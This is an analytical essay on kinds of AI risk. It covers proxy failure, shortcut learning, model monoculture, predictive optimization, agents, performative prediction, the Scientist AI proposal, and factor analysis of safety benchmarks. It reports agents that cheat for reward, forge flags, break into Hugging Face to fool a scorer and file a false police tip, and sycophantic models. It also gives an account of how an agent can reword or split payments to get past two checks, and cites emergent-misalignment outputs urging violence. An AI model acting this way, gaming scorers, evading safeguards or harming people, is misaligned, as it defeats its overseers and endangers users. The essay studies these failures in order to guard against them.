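Training had probably taught them to be. In one training task that OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that cheating of this sort increased over the training runs behind the incident. (Whether rewarding one kind of misconduct also produces unrelated kinds, known as emergent misalignment, is a separate question.)

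### Shortcuts that stop working

A system can also fail when the measure is exactly right. If two rules give the same answer on every training example, they earn the same score, so training may produce either one. Developers won't see the difference until a case arises on which the rules disagree. Researchers call this *shortcut learning* when the system has learned an unintended rule.

In a 2018 study, Zech and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two sources. About a third of the X-rays from one source showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. A network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, and that alone was a good predictor of pneumonia. Classifiers trained on the combined images did well on new images from the same two sources but worse on images from a third source.

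Agents can make the same mistake about goals, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training the agent had earned the same amount whether it was pursuing the coin or just heading for the end of the level.

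The pneumonia classifier and the game-playing agent are more likely to share a cause than the three proxy cases are, because removing the coincidence from the training data is the remedy for both. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer. The corresponding step for X-rays is to make the proportion of pneumonia cases the same for every hospital in the training data. The failures do look different from outside, since the agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but towards the wrong place, whereas the classifier gave wrong answers.

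Something similar may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training led them to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off. The example is ambiguous because training sometimes rewarded the improvised channels too.

### One model in many products

In farming, a monoculture means that every field holds the same crop, so one blight can destroy them all. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalizing the idea for algorithms. Each employer may do best by adopting the most accurate screening tool, but if they all adopt the same one, they all turn away the same people, and society can end up worse off than with noisier, independent judgments. Bommasani and colleagues later measured the extent to which systems with shared components exclude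 the same individuals.

Correlated errors also make second opinions less valuable. If $N$ forecasters have errors of equal size, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their average is only as accurate as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same language model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Between models from different families the correlation was 0.40, which makes ten of them worth about 2.2.

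*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Three different companies developed these models, so the reason can't be a common base model, though it might be overlapping training data. But some of the correlation is an artefact, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three people who knew nothing and answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, which the researcher has to choose. The gap between 0.68 and 0.40 is therefore better evidence about shared models than any single correlation, since the same researchers measured both in the same way.

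These experiments tested the models only on forecasting, so they don't show whether a fault in a model's forecasts also appears when the same model is used to write a letter or run a tool. That seems likely for some faults, such as wrong information about a drug. Even then, a shared base model would explain why several products fail together, but not how the fault got into the model. It also wouldn't explain failures in a credit-scoring formula that contains no language model.

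### Schools and hospitals do it too

Proxy failure is much older than AI. In 2001 Britain's National Audit Office reported that nine hospital trusts, under pressure to meet targets, had improperly altered their waiting lists. In 2011 state investigators in Georgia named 178 teachers and principals in a cheating scandal in Atlanta, where staff had corrected pupils' answers on tests that officials used to judge the schools. The Atlanta teachers tampered with the record to satisfy a scorer, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do. Studying the Atlanta case would have prepared someone better for the Hugging Face incident than studying the health-care algorithm.

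That is awkward for anyone who wants to define AI risk by proxy failure. If what we learn about one member of a category should project to the others, another AI system should have been the best guide here, but a school was better. Shortcuts and monocultures also occur outside AI. Pupils memorise the wording of old exam questions, and banks can all rely on the same credit rating. If these causes define real kinds, the kinds include many human institutions and leave out some AI risks, such as the voice-cloning scam.

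Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021) reports a proposal that follows from this. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, and two colleagues urged the US government to presume that AI risks are extensions of the risks of older technology unless someone shows otherwise. Grotto's example was bias in credit reporting, which was a problem long before lenders used AI. The presumption is reasonable, but one could try to rebut it in at least three ways.

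One is *optimisation pressure*, or how hard a process searches for a high score. In the example with one wild error in a thousand cases, a manager who picks the best of ten has only a 1% chance of encountering one. A training process that picks the best of ten thousand will encounter about ten on average, and one of those will almost certainly be picked. The same proxy works well for the manager and fails completely for the training process. This is the best argument that AI adds something, because more of the same search leads to a different result. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the typical pattern, in which training on a proxy first improves performance on the true goal and then, past some point, makes it worse.

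Scale is less distinctive. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when the company withdrew its GPT-4o update, so one training mistake could affect an enormous number of conversations. But a national exam also affects millions of pupils at once, and no education ministry could undo a bad one in the 24 hours or so that OpenAI took to restore the old model.

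The three failures differ widely in how opaque they are. Obermeyer and colleagues could fully understand the health-care tool once they had access to its data and its target, which commercial secrecy mainly kept from outsiders. OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasoning, so METR could study why they acted as they did more directly than investigators could with the Atlanta teachers. Sycophancy is the most opaque of the three, since researchers disagree about its origin even in models whose developers have published nearly all of the training data.

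So intense optimisation does seem to add something, but not all AI involves much of it: a simple credit-scoring formula, for example, involves little. It supports a narrower category, roughly "systems trained very hard against a score", which includes chatbots and agents but only some predictive systems.

### One mechanism or one description?

The three proxy cases all fit $P = V + E$, but the error arises differently in each. The health-care tool reproduced an error caused by unequal spending that predated it. With sycophancy, training makes answers with a favourable error more common. OpenAI's agents created errors themselves during the test by forging flags and researching ways to fake their own records.

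This matters when choosing a remedy. A better target removed most of the bias from the health-care tool, which could not respond to the change. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. That requires a detector for agreement, and they warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes, which would make it another flawed proxy. With the agents, a stricter measure might have backfired. They could have submitted their forged flags on the first day, but they turned to Hugging Face because they believed the scorer was stricter. The cancer drug vemurafenib had a similar problem with colorectal tumours.

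Other remedies suggest that sycophancy and the break-in are more closely related than either is to the health-care case. Before OpenAI restored the old model, it reduced much of GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In preliminary experiments after the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce its models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold. This remedy isn't available for a cost-prediction formula, which can't follow instructions. Instructions may suppress the behaviour without removing its cause, but they work on chatbots and agents because both are language models that follow them.

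The three cases share a mechanism only if we describe it coarsely, as Craver's objection would lead us to expect. The coarse description is still somewhat useful. An auditor examining nH Predict, the tool in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, could use it to ask what the tool's target stands in for. The auditor could draw a more specific lesson from the health-care algorithm. If a tool like nH Predict learns from how long earlier patients stayed in care, its target is the care they received, which depends partly on what insurers were willing to pay for, so it may underestimate what patients need. The Hugging Face incident would add little, because a forecasting formula can't search for whatever scores it.

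## Where do the three classes of system cause harm differently?

OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their scorer, which a forecasting formula can't do. Differences like this are the strongest reason to treat the dangers of predictive systems, generative models and agents as separate kinds. Even if all three go wrong in training for related reasons, the resulting faults harm people through a different process in each class. The classes also differ in who can interrupt that process and how long that person has to do it.

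### Three paths from system to harm

A predictive system outputs a number, which causes harm only when an institution applies a decision rule to it, such as "refuse the loan if the predicted chance of default is above 20%". The harm depends on the rule as much as on the number. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used its cost forecasts to offer patients extra care, but an insurer could use the same forecasts to raise those patients' premiums.

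The institution can change the rule before anyone applies it, an employee can overrule the score in a particular case, and the person affected can appeal afterwards. Institutions work through letters and hearings, which often leaves time for these corrections. But employees have to be free to disagree with the score, and the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth lawsuit allege that employees were not free to do so.

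A generative model's output does harm through a person who believes or uses it. A sycophantic chatbot can harm its own user, who could in principle prevent the harm by doubting the answer. A cloned voice harms someone else when a fraudster plays it over the phone. The developer can refuse the fraudster's request, and a bank can query the payment. The fraud against Deborah Del Mastro lasted five hours, and a call to her daughter's workplace during that time would probably have exposed it. But once someone has copied a recording or downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back.

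An agent's actions take effect without anyone having to believe or approve them. Claude submitted its false tip about a murder directly through the Philadelphia police website, and only a spam filter kept it from the detectives. The people who can interrupt an agent are those who set its permissions beforehand, anyone who monitors it while it runs, and the owners of the systems it acts on, though they may have only seconds to do so.

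An agent may also keep trying after it meets an obstacle, whereas a credit-scoring formula finishes once it has produced a score. When a website refuses an agent's request, the surrounding software adds the error message to the model's input, and the model generates another attempt. This loop makes the agent persist even if nobody intended it to.

### Flaws that better accuracy would not cure

If predictive systems form a distinct class, they should share problems that we can expect to find in new ones. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* that a narrower class of these systems does share such problems. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college does this if it admits applicants based on their predicted first-year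 grades, but not if it applies a hand-written rule about test scores or uses software that imitates its admissions officers' past decisions.

Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and web pages and found 47 applications that fit the definition. They studied eight of these closely, including COMPAS, which American courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and ImpactPro, the health-care tool with the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered. They found the same seven flaws again and again:

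1. *A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.* A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving because of a move to another city.
2. *The target differs from what people care about.* Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but COMPAS predicts who will be re-arrested.
3. *The training data don't match the place of use.* In some areas that use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts there detain too many people.
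4. *Social outcomes are hard to predict.* COMPAS has access to 137 features of each defendant, but a simple model with two does about as well.
5. *Error rates differ between groups.* If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated tool can't give both the same rate of false alarms.
6. *People can't effectively contest the result.* In a Dutch scandal, a welfare system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data, and the cabinet eventually resigned.
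7. *People change their behaviour to suit the tool.* American officials considered allocating kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed young would have scored better, so the rule would have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys.

Wang and colleagues examined eight applications for seven flaws and report some evidence for all 56 combinations. In 34 of them the evidence is partial or circumstantial, often because the developer has published little. They also drew the list of flaws partly from past controversies, so it is less surprising that the flaws recur than if they had fixed the list before looking at any cases. Still, one could predict most of these problems without knowing how the eight tools worked internally.

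Developers tend to respond to such criticism by promising a more accurate model, and sometimes poor accuracy is the problem. The health-care technology company Epic said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition scores higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) An outside study in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, explain that one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed.

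Perfectly predicting the target would remove the third and fourth flaws, and also the fifth, since a tool that makes no errors can't make more of them for one group. The other four would remain. A perfect forecast of re-arrest still isn't a forecast of crime, and a perfect forecast of who will drop out doesn't identify the students whom tutoring would help. A flawless kidney score would still reward neglect. Someone who lost a place or a loan would still need an explanation and a way to correct the record.

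Wang and colleagues concluded in 2023 that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify each use, rather than critics having to show the harm. In the 2024 version, they say more mildly that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms". Most of the remedies they discuss change the institution. One is a partial lottery, in which a college picks at random among all applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery could remove much of the harm of a bad ranking without changing the model, but it would not have helped with the Hugging Face break-in.

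### What makes something an agent?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A *policy* is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. The paper motivates this definition with the example of a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe. Nobody would say the rock is trying to block the pipe, and it isn't an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

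The definition doubles as an experiment. A researcher changes what an action leads to, gives the system a chance to find out, and checks whether its behaviour changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

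and if it heads left, with probability 0.30. When the researcher starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns about the change will start heading left.

A thermostat fails this test. If an electrician rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, and would leave it on as the room got colder. But the thermostat's designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, though not the thermostat alone.

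A credit score gives a similar result. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. At first the extra interest doesn't affect who repays, but after a recession it starts to push borrowers into default. The formula still gives the same applicant the same score, so it isn't an agent. But the bank might notice its losses and cut the rate, so the bank and its formula together would be an agent.

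The answer changes if the bank's software retrains the formula every month on recent repayments. The formula then adjusts to the effects of its own scores, even if no employee notices. On the causal definition, the formula and its retraining program together seem to form a rudimentary agent whose only objective is accuracy. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about the "critic", a component of some training systems that learns to predict rewards.

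They also say that a policy usually stops being an agent once training ends, because a frozen policy can't adapt. This is true of a simple game-playing program, but current language-model agents can adapt even with frozen weights, because they read about the consequences of their actions while they work. OpenAI's agents held back their forged flags because they expected a check, and would presumably have submitted them otherwise. This change in behavior meets the definition's requirement for adaptation, and it happened without retraining.

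The definition therefore doesn't divide systems exactly as the three classes do. A voice cloner doesn't adapt to the effects of its recordings, whereas a chatbot may well write a different letter if its user explains how the recipient is likely to react. Kenton and colleagues add that whether something counts as a decision depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model, and that a coarser or finer description may reveal different agents. Craver made much the same point about mechanisms.

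### Hazards that adapt to safeguards

Kenton and colleagues also analyse an agent whose decisions a human can override. They find that the agent generally does worse if it ignores what it knows about the override, so training it to succeed also trains it to adapt to this safeguard, as it would to any other part of its environment.

This upsets an ordinary way of reasoning about safety. Suppose a company has two checks on the payments its software makes, and each stops 90% of the payments that it ought to stop. It is tempting to multiply the failure rates, 0.1 × 0.1, and conclude that only one bad payment in a hundred gets through. The rule for combining two checks, A and B, is really

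$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

where the last term is the probability that B misses a payment that A has already missed. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 assumes that this term is still 10%. That might be about right for typing errors, if the two checks look for different things.

If the software is an agent that can finish its task only by making a forbidden payment, and it learns of each refusal, it can split the payment, reword the description or try another account. The versions that get past A are then no longer a random sample of bad payments, so B's record on typing errors is a poor guide to how many of them it will stop. If the agent finds a version that neither check recognises, the last term is 100% for that version, and combining the checks' past results won't reveal it.

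Retrying makes an agent much more likely to succeed, even without any cleverness. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, an agent that made 100 attempts would have a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that could see which check had stopped it would need about 10 attempts to get past check A. It could then keep whatever had worked and get past check B in about 10 more. It would need about 20 attempts on average, compared with 100 for blind guessing.

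So the protection depends a good deal on what happens after a check refuses a payment. If the company shuts the agent down at the first refusal, the chance of a bad payment goes back to about 1%, provided the agent couldn't study the checks beforehand. A check that blocks the payment but lets the agent carry on offers much less protection, though a specification sheet would list the same 90% for both.

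When parts fail at a fixed rate, engineers can count past failures and use statistics to predict future ones, as long as conditions stay the same. If a hazard adapts, that record goes out of date whenever someone adds a safeguard. It then makes more sense to look for the easiest remaining way to cause harm, for example by paying people to attack the system.

Agents can adapt on their own, whereas with a voice cloner or a loan formula, a person does the adapting. A fraudster who can't get a cloned voice past one bank will try another, and loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit the formula, but the voice cloner and the formula stay the same. People get tired, run out of money and worry about prison, while an agent can keep trying at little cost, and in many copies at once.

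### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The contrast between a passive forecast and an active agent is imperfect because forecasts can alter the events they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions *performative*. Traffic forecasts, for example, change traffic because drivers avoid the roads that are forecast to be busy.

They define a model as *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters,

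$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})} \, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})$ is the distribution of cases once people act on the model's predictions, $\ell$ is the penalty for error, and "arg min" gives the parameters with the lowest expected penalty. If a bank retrains a stable model on the data that the model has produced, it gets the same model.

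Suppose that 10% of a bank's borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate. The bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point of predicted default ends up adding half a point to the real rate:

$$\text{actual rate} = 10\% + 0.5 \times \text{predicted rate}$$

The bank predicts a 10% default rate, sets its interest accordingly, and sees 15% of borrowers default. It retrains the model, predicts 15% and gets 17.5%. The figures rise until they level off at 20%, because a forecast of 20% produces a default rate of 20%. An auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would now find nothing wrong, even though the higher interest has caused half of the defaults.

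Retraining doesn't always converge like this. If each percentage point of predicted defaults added 1.2 points to the real rate, the forecast would climb until everyone defaulted. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that when predictions strongly influence outcomes, a single stable model may not exist, or may be extremely hard to compute. But *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a suitable form of retraining converges even under very strong influence, as long as some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. The same analysis covers language models trained on text from earlier language models, so the same kind of feedback loop can occur in both a credit score and a chatbot.

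So far the bank's model only follows the data. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an *optimal* one, which has the lowest error once its own influence is taken into account. In a version of one of their examples, a coin's chance of landing heads is $0.6 + 0.2f$, where $f$ is the published forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, since the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But the forecast with the lowest average squared error is about 83%, at which the coin lands heads about 77% of the time. This exaggerated forecast has lower error because it makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

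A system trained only on past tosses would have no incentive to exaggerate. If developers instead rewarded a system for its accuracy after publication, it would have an incentive to exaggerate, and would then be influencing how the coin lands. Both systems only publish a number, so the difference comes from their training.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases a safety proposal on this distinction. It argues that very capable agents could escape human control, and that developers should build a "Scientist AI" instead. This system would generate theories to explain observations and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. According to the paper, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, *affordances* (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very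 few affordances and, if the design worked, no goals.

To keep goals from emerging, the system would be trained on a fixed set of data and never rewarded for the effects of its answers. It would keep no memory between questions. Users could ask what would happen if nobody read the answer, which removes the incentive to publish a self-fulfilling forecast. Besides helping scientists, the system could act as a guardrail for agents. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the system estimates the consequences before the patch is installed. If the estimated chance of harm is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

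Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version of the argument. To help bring about a catastrophe, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many related questions, in a way that fits together. Random errors are unlikely to line up like this. The main result is a bound:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

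$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, and $C$ is how much training could increase that share. In effect, the aim is to turn an adaptive hazard into one whose failures are random, so that multiplying small probabilities makes sense again.

The bound is only as strong as the argument that $C$ and $R$ are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $C$ is small because training never rewards consequences, but they assume this rather than prove it. They also specify how to prepare the training data but don't give a finished method for doing so. Their guarantee doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built around the predictor.

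That last exclusion leads to the main objection, that predictors are easy to turn into agents. Bengio and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have other software carry out each answer, and feed back the results. The predictor would be unchanged, but the combination would pass Kenton's test, because the answers would change if the actions had different effects. Companies also have a strong motive to do this. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) acknowledges that AI may not need agency to outperform people, but predicts that economic pressure will reduce human oversight and push developers towards fully autonomous agents.

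Evidence that the predictor is safe might not apply to such an agent either. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) criticises tests that ask a language model short, hypothetical questions and use the answers to judge how an agent built on it would behave. The paper describes the idea that the answers predict the agent's behaviour as a strong assumption with little support, but also describes the evidence against it as preliminary.

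Bengio and colleagues reply that any agency should sit in separate code that people can read and audit, where its goals are explicit. This seems an advantage over an agent whose goals are hidden in its weights. It makes the predictor a safer component, but the safety of the finished system depends on what people connect to it, and a company in a hurry could leave out the guardrail.

### Kind or degree?

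Many systems fall between predictors and agents, which suggests that the two are not separate kinds. Examples include a credit-scoring model that retrains every month and a chatbot that can search the web but not send email. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) calls a question-answering system agentic if it either directs its own work towards a goal or has access to an environment, and a system can do one without the other. Bengio and colleagues treat all three of their ingredients of agency as matters of degree.

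Recommendation systems are especially hard to classify. Kenton and colleagues discuss a designer who worries that a recommender will push users towards extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions click more predictably. The designer has it maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. But if the user model is built from past click data, it reflects how people's opinions shift in response to recommendations. The recommender's policy then still adapts to those shifts, as an agent's would, even though someone who looked only at its output, a ranked list, would call it a predictive system.

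The three classes therefore differ only in degree. Adaptiveness is also a matter of degree, since it depends on how many attempts a system gets and how much it learns from each. An agent that has to stop at the first refusal is closer in adaptiveness to a thermostat than to the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

A difference of degree can still matter a great deal. Going from one attempt to a hundred raised the chance of defeating the two payment checks from 1% to 63%, without any change in the model. Somewhere in that range, it stops making sense to rely on a measured failure rate. The permissions, the monitoring and the rule for stopping determine where that point lies, so "agent" on a product label is a poor guide to it.

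One product can also cause harm in more than one way. For example, an insurer's agent might both forecast a patient's needs and send the refusal letter. The forecast may have every flaw that Wang and colleagues list, so a patient who is refused care needs an explanation and someone to appeal to. If the insurer's records system blocks the agent from opening a file, the agent may try to get around the block, so the insurer also needs a monitor that can stop it. The insurer needs both safeguards because each addresses only one of these harms.

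## Do harmful behaviours in language models occur together?

Predictive systems, generative models and agents cause harm in different ways, but a single language model can also misbehave in many ways. It may help a user plan a fraud, invent a medical fact, flatter someone into a bad decision or break a rule to finish a task. If models that do one of these things usually do the others too, then finding one gives a developer evidence about the rest. "Misalignment", meaning ends or dispositions that nobody intended a system to have, would then name a real cluster. Psychologists asked much the same question about mental disorders when they proposed the *p* factor.

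Researchers have looked for clusters of harmful behaviours by giving many models the same tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. They have also trained one harmful behaviour into a model to see what else changes, which is better evidence about causes. Both methods need a system that responds to many kinds of prompts. A credit-scoring formula only outputs a score, so the results don't apply to it.

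### Estimating a tendency from test answers

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for marking the answers. The percentage of answers that pass is easy to calculate, but it counts every prompt equally, including those that nearly every model passes. *Item response theory*, which exam designers use, estimates how informative each prompt is and how each model tends to behave at the same time. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

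$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's "ability", which just means its tendency to give the answers the benchmark rewards. The prompt's difficulty, $b$, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. The prompt's discrimination, $a$, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. Suppose two models have abilities of 1 and −1, and a prompt has a difficulty of 0. If $a$ is 1, the models pass 73% and 27% of the time. If $a$ is 3, they pass 95% and 5% of the time, so a single answer is much better evidence of which model gave it.

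*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to the answers of up to 192 language models to 5,255 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. With so many prompts and so few models, some prompts will look highly discriminating by chance. When the researchers split the models into two halves, the 25 prompts from one benchmark that discriminated most in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second. They therefore added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, which raised the figure to 68%.

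They estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, which gave eight numbers for each of the 134 models with complete data. They used *factor analysis*, the method that also produced the *p* factor, to look for a few unobserved variables that could explain the eight abilities. With several factors, the equation for *p* has a term for each one, and a benchmark's *loading* on a factor is how strongly it depends on that factor. A program searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data. Extra factors improve the fit even when they capture only noise, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. A common rule is to keep a factor only if it explains more than the corresponding factor in random data.

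### Strict models are not especially truthful

One factor explained 47% of the variation in the eight abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three and named them after the benchmarks that load on them:

- *Refusal strictness.* HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and one other set of harmful requests load on one end of this factor. OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts look dangerous but are harmless, loads on the other.
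- *Truthfulness.* This factor combines TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
- *Contextual harm.* This factor combines AdvBench, also a set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, which covers health questions.

Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and both correlate at around −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, so models that reliably refuse harmful requests also tend to refuse harmless ones. A developer could raise a model's average on a typical set of safety benchmarks just by making it refuse more requests, harmful or not.

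Refusal strictness and truthfulness correlate at 0.01, so one clearly does not predict the other, even though people routinely class both as "safety". For example, someone who knows only that a model won't explain how to build a bomb has no reason to trust what it says about history.

I would put less weight on the third factor.

Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC are scored by matching fixed strings of text, so their scores may correlate partly because this crude method produces the same errors on both. The statistical criteria also give different results on whether to keep a third factor, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" factors as firmly established.

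A study from earlier in the year seems to contradict even that. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a dataset of harmful prompts in ten languages and 18 categories of harm. The largest dimension in the results was 7.37 times as large as the next. They concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional, because models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others.

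The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of test set. Every MultiJail prompt is harmful, and a model passes by refusing. The dataset has no questions that test truthfulness and no harmless requests that a strict model would wrongly refuse, so it could hardly have revealed either dimension. Zhang and colleagues probably measured what Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, and found that it extends across many subjects. That generalisation is useful in itself, because theft and weapons have little in common except that models should refuse to help with them.

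Even this finding has weak points. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, most of them run at several randomness settings, so they are less varied than 61 separate models would be. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, barely above the researchers' threshold of 3.

### Do safety tests for agents agree?

AI agents can do harm through their actions as well as their answers, and they have their own safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on four of these benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks on request. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in the material it reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a performance target.

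The researchers measured how well the tests' rankings agreed using *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if every test ranks the models in the same order. Four random rankings would average 0.25, and the actual figure was 0.10, so the tests agreed no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules on ODCV-Bench, yet the hidden instructions in AgentDojo worked on it every time.

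The overall figure exaggerates the disagreement, though. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so that test could barely rank them. It also had only 50 cases per model. Grok's large reversal is harder to attribute to these limitations, because it scored 0.74 on AgentHarm and no other model scored above 0.20.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to be careful with small groups of models. Across 18 models, performance on AgentHarm had almost no correlation (0.02) with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents at work and labels them safe or unsafe. Among the first seven models tested, the correlation had been −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. A quarter of the random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

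A benchmark's scoring rule can also mislead. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that labels everything "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower.

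Wang and colleagues also asked whether the safety tests measure anything beyond general capability, which they estimated from two tests of academic knowledge. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with one of the knowledge tests, but the ability to recognise harmless records correlated at only 0.16 with the same test. On AgentHarm, low capability can improve a model's score, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but was among the weakest models on academic questions, so incompetence may have improved its score.

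After adjusting for academic knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation, 0.72, between AgentHarm scores and scores on a test of *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. The estimate is based on 19 models, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the correlation again seems to reflect how strictly models refuse, this time as agents as well as chatbots. The correlation with blackmail and leaking in fictional office scenarios was much weaker, at 0.13. The evidence from test scores therefore supports a cluster of refusal behaviours better than a general factor of misalignment.

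### Training one bad habit

Correlations between scores don't show what causes them, as with psychiatric symptoms, but an experiment can change one behaviour and test whether others change too. In a January 2026 *Nature* paper, Betley and colleagues reported *fine-tuning* GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which means training the finished model further on examples of it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

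*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow task. Researchers first produced it by training models on insecure code, and have since done so with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. It is the best evidence so far that different harmful behaviours share a cause, because models trained on the insecure code gave violent answers even though the code contained nothing about violence.

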